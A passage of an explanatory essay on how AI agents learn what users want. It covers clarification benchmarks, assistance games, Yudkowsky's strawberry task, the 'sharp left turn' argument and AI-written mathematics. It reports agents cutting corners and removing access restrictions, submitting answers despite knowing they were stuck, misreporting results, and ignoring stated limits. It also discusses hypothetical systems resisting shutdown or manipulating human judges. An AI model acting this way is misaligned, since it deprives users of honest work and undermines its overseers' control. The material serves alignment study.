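*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, tested whether agents recognise such guesses. Trained annotators took 300 tasks, half database queries and half software repairs, and put three to five gaps in each. Some instructions were vague and others contradicted themselves. For example, a query might ask for "quick pit stops" in motor racing when nothing defines "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which supplied the missing detail only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

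The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, and the percentage of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Queries: full information / may ask | Gaps found | Repairs: full information / may ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 / 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 / 9.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 / 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 / 5.3 | 36.2 |
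| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 / 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 / 1.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 / 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 / 2.0 | 23.5 |

The models could do nearly all of the database tasks when they had the details, so the drop reflects a failure to get them. The test is severe, though, because the researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never completed without asking, and an agent had to fill every gap to succeed. If an agent has an independent 61 per cent chance of finding each gap, it finds all of four gaps only about 14 per cent of the time. Ordinary instructions probably contain fewer gaps that an agent must fill and cannot guess.

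Asking about everything would not have earned a good mark either. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps found (recall) with the share of questions that hit a gap (precision):

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, and scores 14.5 per cent.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models mostly worked from wrong beliefs and seldom noticed anything to ask about, so giving them the question tool hardly changed their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it had a problem, but acting on a gap is evidently a separate skill from noticing it. In 45 per cent of the failures the researchers classed under alignment, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

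The study also qualifies the advice to ask early. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the written task. For example, a request for a school's "overall" rating looks complete until the agent opens the table and finds seven columns of ratings. Detection of contradictions fell the least, because they are often visible in the instruction itself. An agent can confirm what it should produce at the start, but it will discover many other gaps only by starting work. This is a reason to begin with steps it can undo, such as reading and listing, and to ask before the first step it can't.

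Training can improve a model's ability to ask useful questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap in the instruction, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. On tasks it had not trained on, the model then asked better questions and completed more of the tasks. A model trained only on database queries also improved on software repairs, and the reverse was also true, so the training taught more than which database terms are vague. But to reward the right questions, somebody had to list the gaps in each training task.

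### Games in which only one player knows the goal

The agents so far treat a question as an interruption to a job they are otherwise doing alone. A body of theory starts from the other end. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The assistant has to learn it from what the person does. Both try to maximise:

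expected sum over all steps *t* of *γ*^(*t* − 1) × *R*(state, person's action, assistant's action; *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the goal, such as the design of a house, and *γ*, a number up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. The assistant never observes *θ*, so it does best by acting where it is fairly sure, holding back where it isn't, and doing things that reveal more about *θ*, including asking when the game allows it. Inverse reward design also keeps the robot uncertain about its reward, but Alice leaves after writing her reward function, while the person in an assistance game keeps supplying evidence.

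The reward also depends on whether the agent achieves the goal, not on whether the person approves. A simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object would earn no reward, even if the video looked convincing.

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in the block-building game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without knowing the design. The two share a score, which rises by 1 for each block correctly placed or removed and falls by 1 for each mistake.

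Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero trains separate parts of the assistant's network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A planning program uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one.

The researchers compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. The first two columns of figures come from a simulated player, and the last from real players, who rated each assistant out of 5.

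| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built | Rating by real players |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks. Nobody had trained it specifically to do this. The behavior follows from treating the player's action as evidence about the design.

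These houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, so they are new instances of a familiar task. The players could also see the finished design as a transparent outline, so they always knew exactly what they wanted. The assistant also needs a model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs by combining a planner with data from 18 recorded sessions by five people, because models that assumed nearly perfect play predicted people badly. The model of the player therefore still contains the assumptions about people that Armstrong and Mindermann found unavoidable.

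The assistant learned only from building actions and never asked a question in words. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, treating each message in a conversation as a move in the game. A language model trained this way would be rewarded for finishing the user's task over many turns, which would encourage it to ask questions before answering.

### Asking in order to avoid disaster

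An assistant that misplaces a block can remove it, but some mistakes end the whole attempt, and an agent that learns by trial and error will eventually make one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out how often such an agent must ask for help.

In the model, the agent meets a situation in each of *T* rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them, but it can assume that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, the same action is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

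The first result is that an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero as *T* grows is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would. This can happen when the situations are divided into a great many sections, and the safe action in one gives no hint about the safe action in the next. An agent that asks ever more rarely will ask nothing in most sections, and there it can only guess. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, since a safe situation is never far away, but the risks accumulate. An agent that runs a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds has less than a one in 20,000 chance of avoiding one throughout.

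The second result is that questions can become rare if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of rules that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where no single mistake is fatal. Both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor then approach zero as *T* grows. The proof covers two standard versions of the learnability condition, one of which also limits how precisely an adversary can choose the situations.

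The method behind this result has three parts:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate rule, lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor, and picks a rule at random according to the weights.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor anyway, to keep the weights accurate.
3. It also asks whenever the situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take.

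The first two parts limit the number of mistakes. The third keeps each mistake small, because the agent acts alone only when it is close to something the mentor has shown it. In DAgger, by contrast, the expert labels states only after the learner has reached them, which is too late if one of them is fatal.

The theorem guarantees that asking becomes rare only in the long run, which may be very long. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed limit on the rate of asking over *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), ignoring slower-changing factors. Halving that limit takes 64 times as many rounds when *n* is 1, and about 4.4 trillion times as many when *n* is 10. The agent might ask far less often than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Gulati and colleagues cite this work only for the need to keep asking and omit the result that asking becomes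 rare.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends the earlier positive result to agents that must also get something done. In their example, an agent faces two actions it has never tried, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from experience which is which, so no learning method can guarantee success without help, but asking its mentor one question is enough. They prove that an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even where it can never undo a mistake or start again.

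The third part of the method is the useful one for a novel task, but an agent that asks in every unfamiliar situation would ask at nearly every step, because everything about the task may be far from what the mentor has shown. The agent also needs a measure of distance that captures what matters. For example, a letter to a cousin who knows about the death and one to a cousin who doesn't may differ by only a name, even though the difference between the cousins is important.

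### Interviews and published rules

An assistant can also interview the user before it starts work. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* calls its version GATE. The language model chooses its own questions, asks them in ordinary words, and infers from the answers what the user wants. In the first experiments, this was sometimes more accurate than having people label examples or write a prompt, and took them less effort. The researchers call the evidence initial. Their model relied on simple prompting and kept no explicit record of what it was unsure about, and they left more complicated work, such as software design and medical decisions, for later.

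Interviews help with an unfamiliar job because the model can raise things the user has forgotten. Alice left overnight flights out of her reward because her assistant had never booked one, but a model with knowledge of how people travel might well have brought them up. Interviews seem to miss gaps that come to light only after the agent has started work, as most of those in HiL-Bench did.

Developers' published rules mention asking but don't specify exactly when a model should ask. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes the files (OpenAI, 2025). To prevent this, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects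 a model working as an agent to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

The two fit together if the agent asks only when a wrong guess would do serious harm, much as in the formula for the newsletter. But "as appropriate" gives none of the numbers that formula needs. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the corresponding rule from an earlier edition, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which OpenAI ranked as a guideline. Stating the assumption is often less of a burden on the user than asking. An assistant that writes "I'm treating the chess newsletter as unwanted and will cancel it tonight" gives the daughter a chance to object without requiring a reply, though only if she reads the message in time.

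Some gaps concern what the agent is allowed to do. A user who asks an agent to finish a report may not mention that it should leave the access controls alone. Pu and colleagues read through their agents' runs on incomplete tasks and noticed agents cutting corners and removing restrictions. Asking a question would help here only if the agent treated the limits of its permission as a reason to stop.

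### When the user does not know either

In all of these experiments, someone had the answer. The simulated users held the text that the researchers had removed, the Minecraft players had the design on the screen, and the mentor always had an action to show. Trinh and colleagues required every gap to have a single unambiguous resolution. This makes the results easy to score, but it leaves out users who don't have the answer themselves, which is the most likely situation when the task is new to them too.

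The daughter may have no idea whether the chess club's newsletter mattered to anyone. The formula then needs another factor:

chance that the user can answer × chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

With the earlier figures, a guess that is wrong 20 per cent of the time loses her six minutes on average. If there is only a one in four chance that she knows the answer, asking her saves an average of 1.5 minutes but takes two. Asking is then no longer worthwhile, even though the guess is as likely to be wrong as before.

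She might still be able to find out, for instance by ringing the club. Or she might have no view until she sees what the choice involves. Two draft lists of subscriptions would then help her more than a direct question, just as comparing clips helped people who could not describe a backflip. If neither approach prevents the mistake, the assistant can make it easier to undo. It could move the newsletters to a folder and leave the account open for a month.

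A person who doesn't know the answer may also guess. If the daughter guesses "cancel it", a system that takes her word as final will treat her guess as the family's wish, and it may apply the same rule to the next ten subscriptions. The theory of asking for help has the same weakness, because the agent can at best become nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to use the system.

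## Two identical strawberries: a task chosen because nobody can show it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, devised a task that no expert can advise on. An AI system has to put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical down to their cells, but need not be identical at the molecular level.

Nobody can make such strawberries today, so the system would have to invent the biotechnology. But the laws of physics clearly allow them, and making them raises no deep moral question. In the podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (MIRI, 2018), Yudkowsky says that getting an advanced AI to make them without wrecking everything else is already 90 per cent of the alignment problem, if not 99. He thinks people who look for a clever English sentence that implies the right behaviour are working on the wrong part of the problem.

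Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), explains what each part of the task tests. Copying a strawberry cell by cell requires a very capable system. If the system makes the copy rather than doing something else, its makers have shown they can direct it at a goal they chose. If it then does nothing else, it is probably corrigible, meaning it accepts limits and lets people correct it or switch it off. Alternatively, it might stop because it shares people's intuitive sense of what doing nothing means, which is delicate to convey.

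A system could succeed completely at the other parts and still fail at the last. Yudkowsky imagines one that delivers the strawberries and then builds giant fortresses around them, to make the probability that they are on the plate as close to 1 as possible.

### Paint all the cars pink

Yudkowsky had earlier described the general difficulty in articles for Arbital, an online reference site. The entry on task identification, now on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the problem of communicating the next task to an AI and identifying which outcomes count as fulfilling it. It adds that if developers can't change how a system represents its tasks, they may have to convey each one with labelled cases instead of words.

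When a user asks an AI system for a strawberry, task identification means getting across that a plastic strawberry won't do. Whether the system may rob someone to get a real one is part of a wider problem, which Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* divides into three parts. The system must be able to identify outcomes in which the task is done, and it must find a way to reach one without bad side effects. The user must also be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

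To illustrate the wider problem, Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses a request to paint all the cars on Earth pink, which leaves a great deal unspecified.

| What the user means | What a literal-minded system might do |
|---|---|
| Paint the cars that exist | Fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars |
| Paint only cars | Paint everything, so as not to miss anything that might count as a car |
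| Make them pink | Paint them white, which is cheaper and looks pink under pink light |
| Don't hurt anyone | Run over people who are in the way, or use poisonous paint to save money |
| Stop everything when told to | Switch itself off but leave its painting machines running |

Showing the system a picture of a pink car and telling it to "do this" would be worse. It might try to get more pink pixels in front of its camera, or to make people take more pictures of cars.

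Anyone who has seen a car painted could add to the table, because they know how the job normally goes and can imagine how it might go differently. Nobody has seen the strawberry task done, so users don't have that knowledge to draw on. They can still rule out fortresses, but the most dangerous side effects may come from a technique that no one has thought of yet.

### What each specification could contribute

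People can't demonstrate the task. They could show the system ordinary strawberries or skilled laboratory work on other plants, but they have no identical pair to show it and no recording of anyone making one.

Arbital suggests that a system with only a few examples should stay close to them. After being shown 20 good burritos, it would cook another very similar one, and nobody would have to show it a poisonous burrito to stop it from making one. This is sensible for burritos, but a system that stays close to what people have shown it will never invent the biotechnology needed to make two identical strawberries, just as the cautious robot never fetched the geologist's instrument from the lava field.

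A designer could score each plan by the probability that it puts two identical strawberries on the plate. Suppose growing them and stopping scores 0.99, and adding a fortress raises the score to 0.9999. A system that maximises the score then builds the fortress. To prevent this, the designer could subtract 0.001 for each unit of effect a plan has on the rest of the world. If the plan without the fortress has 5 units of effect and the plan with it has 1,000, the scores become 0.985 and about zero, so the system chooses the plan without the fortress.

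The designer now has to say what a unit of effect is. "Nothing else" can't mean no effect at all, because the atoms in the strawberries have to come from somewhere and the work uses energy. In the discussion under Soares's essay, one defender of the thought experiment proposes putting all the supplies in a room or a football stadium and requiring that the system have no large effect outside it. But Arbital warns that a system told to minimise change might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that they don't notice what it has done.

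Even with a good measure, a system that minimises its measured effect as far as it can will tend to find loopholes in the measure. Arbital calls the missing property mild optimization, meaning that the system does the job well enough, keeps side effects reasonably small, and stops. Accepting any plan that scores above, say, 0.98 doesn't guarantee this, because a plan to build a second system that maximises the score without restraint would also pass.

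Human judges could compare the two strawberries with instruments, but they can't inspect every side effect. A system can also learn to pursue the judges' approval instead of the task. In Arbital's example, one person holds objects up to a camera and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The goals "strawberries" and "whatever makes the second person press the button" both fit all the cases, and a system that learned the second goal might look for ways to manipulate that person. One remedy would be to require the learned goal to connect the object with the button without going through the person.

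A comment under the article describes a milder case with a real robot. Researchers demonstrated putting a block into a slot, trained the robot to recognise success, and then trained it to produce what it recognised. The robot placed the block so that it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was far away. Information about the robot's joint positions apparently fixed the problem, much as white lines had for the simulated hand. In both cases, somebody could find out where the object really was.

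If the system detects the gaps, it could fill some of them by asking the user questions. Arbital describes a classifier that learns from photographs of camouflaged tanks, all taken on sunny days, and of empty forests, all taken on cloudy ones. Brightness is the simplest rule that separates the two sets. A system that looked for other fairly simple rules would find that "tanks" also fits, and could ask which one the user meant. This only works if the user can answer. Arbital also says the system should ask before it develops any new technology, and most of the important steps in the strawberry task involve new technology.

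Yudkowsky uses an analogy to argue that people can't foresee what a smarter system might do, and it also applies here. If someone took the design of an air conditioner back to the Middle Ages, people there could study it and still not know that it would cool a room, because it relies on physical laws they hadn't discovered. A user who approves a strawberry plan might be just as unable to tell what it would do. The third part of safe plan identification, in which the user confirms the plan, would then fail even if the system answered every question honestly.

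### Is it a good test?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's essay that the task is unnatural and may be harder than the alignment that matters. About 155,000 people die every day. A system that cared about people would probably not copy a strawberry and then do nothing about those deaths, so it would fail the test because it had good values.

Turner also doubts that training would produce either half of the goal. He thinks it would be very hard to raise a human whose main goal in life was to duplicate one strawberry, and he expects AI systems to form learned goals in a broadly similar way. He also wouldn't expect a system to stop after one success, because the reasoning that led it to breed one puppy, for example, would be triggered again and lead it to breed another. He would rather study how to build AI systems that care about dogs, since people show that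 a mind can come to care about them.

His last point supports Yudkowsky's case as much as it weakens it. If capable systems tend not to stop, it is hard to give one a limited job, whether the job involves strawberries or cars. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether we should want such systems to do limited jobs. Soares recommends giving the first very powerful ones simple, limited goals that end the period of greatest danger, and leaving larger questions about the future until later. The strawberry task is a fair rehearsal for that plan. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith declines to define success by this kind of task because he wants to solve more of the problem.

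Another commenter proposed a more useful test, a robot that enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee, which Chollet also used as an example of broad generalization. The reply was that such a robot can be far less capable than the strawberry task requires, and that people understand coffee well enough to oversee every step. A person could steer the robot by remote control. The coffee test therefore doesn't test what the strawberries are meant to test, whether a system can go beyond what people know while still doing only what they asked.

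It's less certain that the strawberries require going so far. Critics have suggested that ordinary laboratory work might be enough if biologists cut the plant's genome down to the minimum, grew the fruit without the parent plant, and controlled its growth with chemicals and light. Biologists have already started fruit cultures from tomato flowers. One guess is that the project would take a thousand people a hundred years. The obvious difficulty is that small differences between growing cells multiply, so the equipment would have to keep correcting them, perhaps at a scale finer than a single cell.

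If this is right, the task may need persistence more than ideas beyond human understanding, and people could check many of the steps one at a time. The plan would then be easier to verify than the air-conditioner analogy suggests. But "nothing else" would be just as hard to define, and a system with a faster method would have no reason to take a century.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, objects to combining a narrow task with obedience. She considers corrigibility an unnatural property that nobody has defined, even informally. In her comment on the essay, she proposes that the system learn the user's preferences directly. She thinks this is easier, while MIRI thinks it is harder. The system would treat the user as a program running in the world and work out what that program is trying to achieve. It would use only the user's behaviour from before the system existed,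 so it couldn't make its job easier by changing what the user wants.

A system that knew the user's preferences would not need a definition of "nothing else", because it would know which side effects she minds. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system can't infer those preferences from her behaviour without assumptions about people. Kosoy lists other parts that still need work, such as identifying which program is the user. Soares thinks a full account of what humanity values is too difficult a goal for a first system developed under time pressure. It is hard to tell which approach is better while one lacks a definition of corrigibility and the other lacks a finished method.

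### Why capability might travel further than direction

Soares thinks the strawberry problem has a deeper cause, which is that a system's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. CoinRun is a small example of the pattern, since the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles carried over to new levels and its pursuit of the coin did not. Soares expects the same thing on a far larger scale. His argument has four premises:

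1. At some point, an AI system will generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. It probably won't need training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineers.
2. Many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, as it does for arithmetic. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into.
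3. Nothing similar draws a system towards the goal its developers intended. What it pursues is a free parameter, so a system can become excellent at reasoning with almost any goal.
4. Growing capability breaks the restraints that training put in place. A system that pursues nearly any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't bring the coffee if it is off.

If so, developers would lose the ability to direct or stop the system at about the time it becomes able to make the strawberries. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

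He tells a story about a fictional company, OpenMind, to explain why tests wouldn't give warning. OpenMind trains its systems in many video games, where they pursue goals described in English, let designated characters remove them from play, and don't strip-mine the landscape. They also answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes much more capable, and its training to accept shutdown stops working while its skills keep improving.

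### What evidence could test

Soares supports the first premise with human history. Natural selection worked gradually, yet humans came to fly higher and carry more cargo than any other species by using machines. Critics reply that natural selection is unintelligent, or that the invention of culture explains the jump and AI developers can't repeat it. Another reader pointed out that if capability grows little by little, developers can keep adding training data and correct each failure of direction as it appears. The reader conceded that this stops working once people can't tell whether a system's output is good, or if a competitor raises capability recklessly.

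Researchers can check whether skill at tasks outside the training data rises smoothly from one model to the next. A smooth record so far would be evidence against a sudden jump but wouldn't rule one out later. Soares says he might change his mind if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't name the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them.

The second and fourth premises also depend on the assumption that skill at science and the determined pursuit of goals will arrive together. One critic questions this, while granting that the two may have a common logical structure. Mass and energy are equivalent, but people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy did not thereby become able to create large amounts of matter. Similarly, an AI system might become a superb scientist long before it resists shutdown. Developers could investigate this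 by measuring both in successive models. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argue, however, that novel science itself requires much of the ability to pursue goals with determination.

Soares supports the third premise with an analogy to evolution. Selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but it produced people who like good food and sex and who invented condoms. Some critics deny that this is a failure, because humans have reproduced far more successfully than other apes and many have deliberately planned for their family line. Kosoy objects that evolution selects whole patterns of behaviour, whereas an AI system can learn a model of the world, a reward function and a plan separately. She therefore expects direction to carry over better, but not well enough to solve the problem. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes also argues that the analogy is not great.

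Another difference is that apes had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to turn into a motive, whereas a language model trained on human writing has encountered most human concepts before anyone directs it to do anything. A current model asked to paint cars pink would almost certainly infer that the user doesn't want pedestrians run over. This reduces the part of the problem that lies in conveying what we mean.

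Soares anticipated the point and did not find it reassuring. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, he writes, but that doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger drive for the sake of fitness. He is right that a system can understand a request without acting on it, as when Claude Opus 4.6 submitted answers in HiL-Bench after writing that it was stuck. But experiments can measure the gap between understanding and action. Li and colleagues' explanatory documents greatly reduced harmful behaviour in a setting their training conversations didn't cover, which suggests that developers can also train a system to follow direction in some situations outside its training.

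The fourth premise is the easiest to test on existing systems. Developers could use the same method to train models of increasing capability to accept limits, then check whether the training holds less well in the more capable models when they face unfamiliar situations. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* argued in 2025 that such problems hardly affected the behaviour of language-model agents, and that experiments that seemed to show them had other explanations. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes that argument harder to defend, though a faulty reward may explain the break-in better than sound restraints failing.

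In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions how much has to survive. He agrees that alien motives would be dangerous in a system that pursues long-term outcomes with extreme force, but argues that developers don't have to build such systems. He is less worried about systems of intermediate capability, which could help people make later ones safe. For the strawberries, this would mean looking for a system that is good enough at biology but not driven to secure the result by any means. Soares would expect the drive to come with the ability, which brings the dispute back to timing.

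A critic of Arbital's approach suggests having a system learn "nothing else" and the other unstated conditions, and finding out by experiment which are hard. The reply in the same discussion is that a system may appear to have learned a concept perfectly because the test problems resemble the training problems. Nobody can yet set a test problem that resembles the strawberry task. Soares expects little further evidence in advance, so he admits that people who doubt his argument now may keep doubting it until it is too late.

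## Research that nobody has done: directing AI systems past what their users know

AI systems already work on some questions that nobody can answer. In mathematics, people can often say exactly what would count as an answer long before anyone finds one. For example, mathematicians in the eighteenth century stated Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, without knowing how to prove it.

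Lean is a programming language in which people can write a statement and its proof. A program called the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a few basic axioms. Someone who wants the conjecture proved can therefore give an AI system the Lean statement, and the checker will reject anything that doesn't prove it, however strange the method. A proof that only looks right will fail, unlike the simulated hand's grasp, which could win approval just by looking right on video.

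The statement itself can still be wrong. Suppose somebody types Goldbach's conjecture into Lean and forgets to limit it to even numbers above 2. Since 2 is even but isn't the sum of two primes, a system could disprove the typed statement in a line or two without settling the conjecture. Google DeepMind has a public collection of formalized statements, *Formal Conjectures*, which includes over a thousand open problems, and it asks contributors to report and fix mistakes like this.

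### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

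Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI did not publish the prompts either. If the claim is right, one message was enough to explain nearly every task, and almost all the difficulty lay in carrying it out.

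Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A faithful Lean version of that argument would have failed at the step with the error.

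OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. For an earlier batch of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company helped formalize the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness. In October, OpenAI published results at different stages of checking and left much of the remaining work to others.

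### What a Lean proof leaves open

The checker examines only the Lean code, but people usually read the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids, and published a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the two. The code often proves a result only under stronger conditions than OpenAI's paper states, so the checker hasn't confirmed everything in the paper. The Lean proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

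Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. *Unit* (2026), a paper on proof-checking software, suggests giving each idea and step the same name in both versions to make the match easier to inspect. It does not claim that this would prove the versions equivalent.

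The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the statement is true, but it matters a great deal to mathematicians, who usually also want a proof to help them understand why. Melissa Lee of Monash University says a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript on one of that colleague's favourite problems. A Lean statement specifies exactly what to prove, but it doesn't convey that the proof should also help people understand the result.

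It also doesn't show whether the question was worth asking. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the problems were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the Lean statements of those problems recorded the system's own guess at what was worth proving, not a person's request. The checker would accept a valid proof even if the statement were trivial.

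### Two questions with no checker

Most research questions don't come with a statement that a program could check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions. One was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data has changed in a way that means a model's predictions from it may no longer be reliable.

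Both questions came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agents could not look up the findings, and the papers' own authors graded the results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The graders have spent months on the same question, so they can recognise progress that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

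Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for calls to the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but rejected both resulting papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

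The agents gave up their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the second project, the agent tried six approaches, discarded all of them within fourteen hours, and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called that step a "huge leap". Each agent could also send its drafts to AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and its reviews included many of the faults that the authors later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

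Much of this looks like a lack of ability, such as being unable to think of a better experiment, rather than a misunderstanding of what people want. But the agents also ignored plain instructions that took no scientific insight to follow.

| What the researchers asked for or provided | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless a reviewing program judged less to be enough | One settled on a method after 5 hours, the other on its main finding 40 hours early |
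| A paper of at most nine pages | Both papers ran onto a tenth page |
| One paid review from an outside service for each agent | Only one agent used it |
| Encouragement to spend the remaining budget | Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent |

Kirgis and colleagues attribute part of this to the length of the work. The record of a six-day project outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the software condenses it, and the agent can stop following instructions from the first day. In these cases, the person had clearly stated the task's limits and the agent had acknowledged them early.

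The researchers found no sign that the agents were trying to get high marks by deceit. The agents started with claims that would have been easy to promote, and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The core research team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves out of control. The agent also had to produce a paper and could not report that it had failed, which may have encouraged negative findings. To check whether the software around the model had caused the failure, the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software. That agent found better data but otherwise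 failed in much the same way. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

### Ten failures with a score attached

Some research aims to improve a number rather than prove a statement or answer a wholly open question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults of language models to reduce. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways of retraining a small model, tested them and shared the results.

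Three to five public tests measured each fault. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

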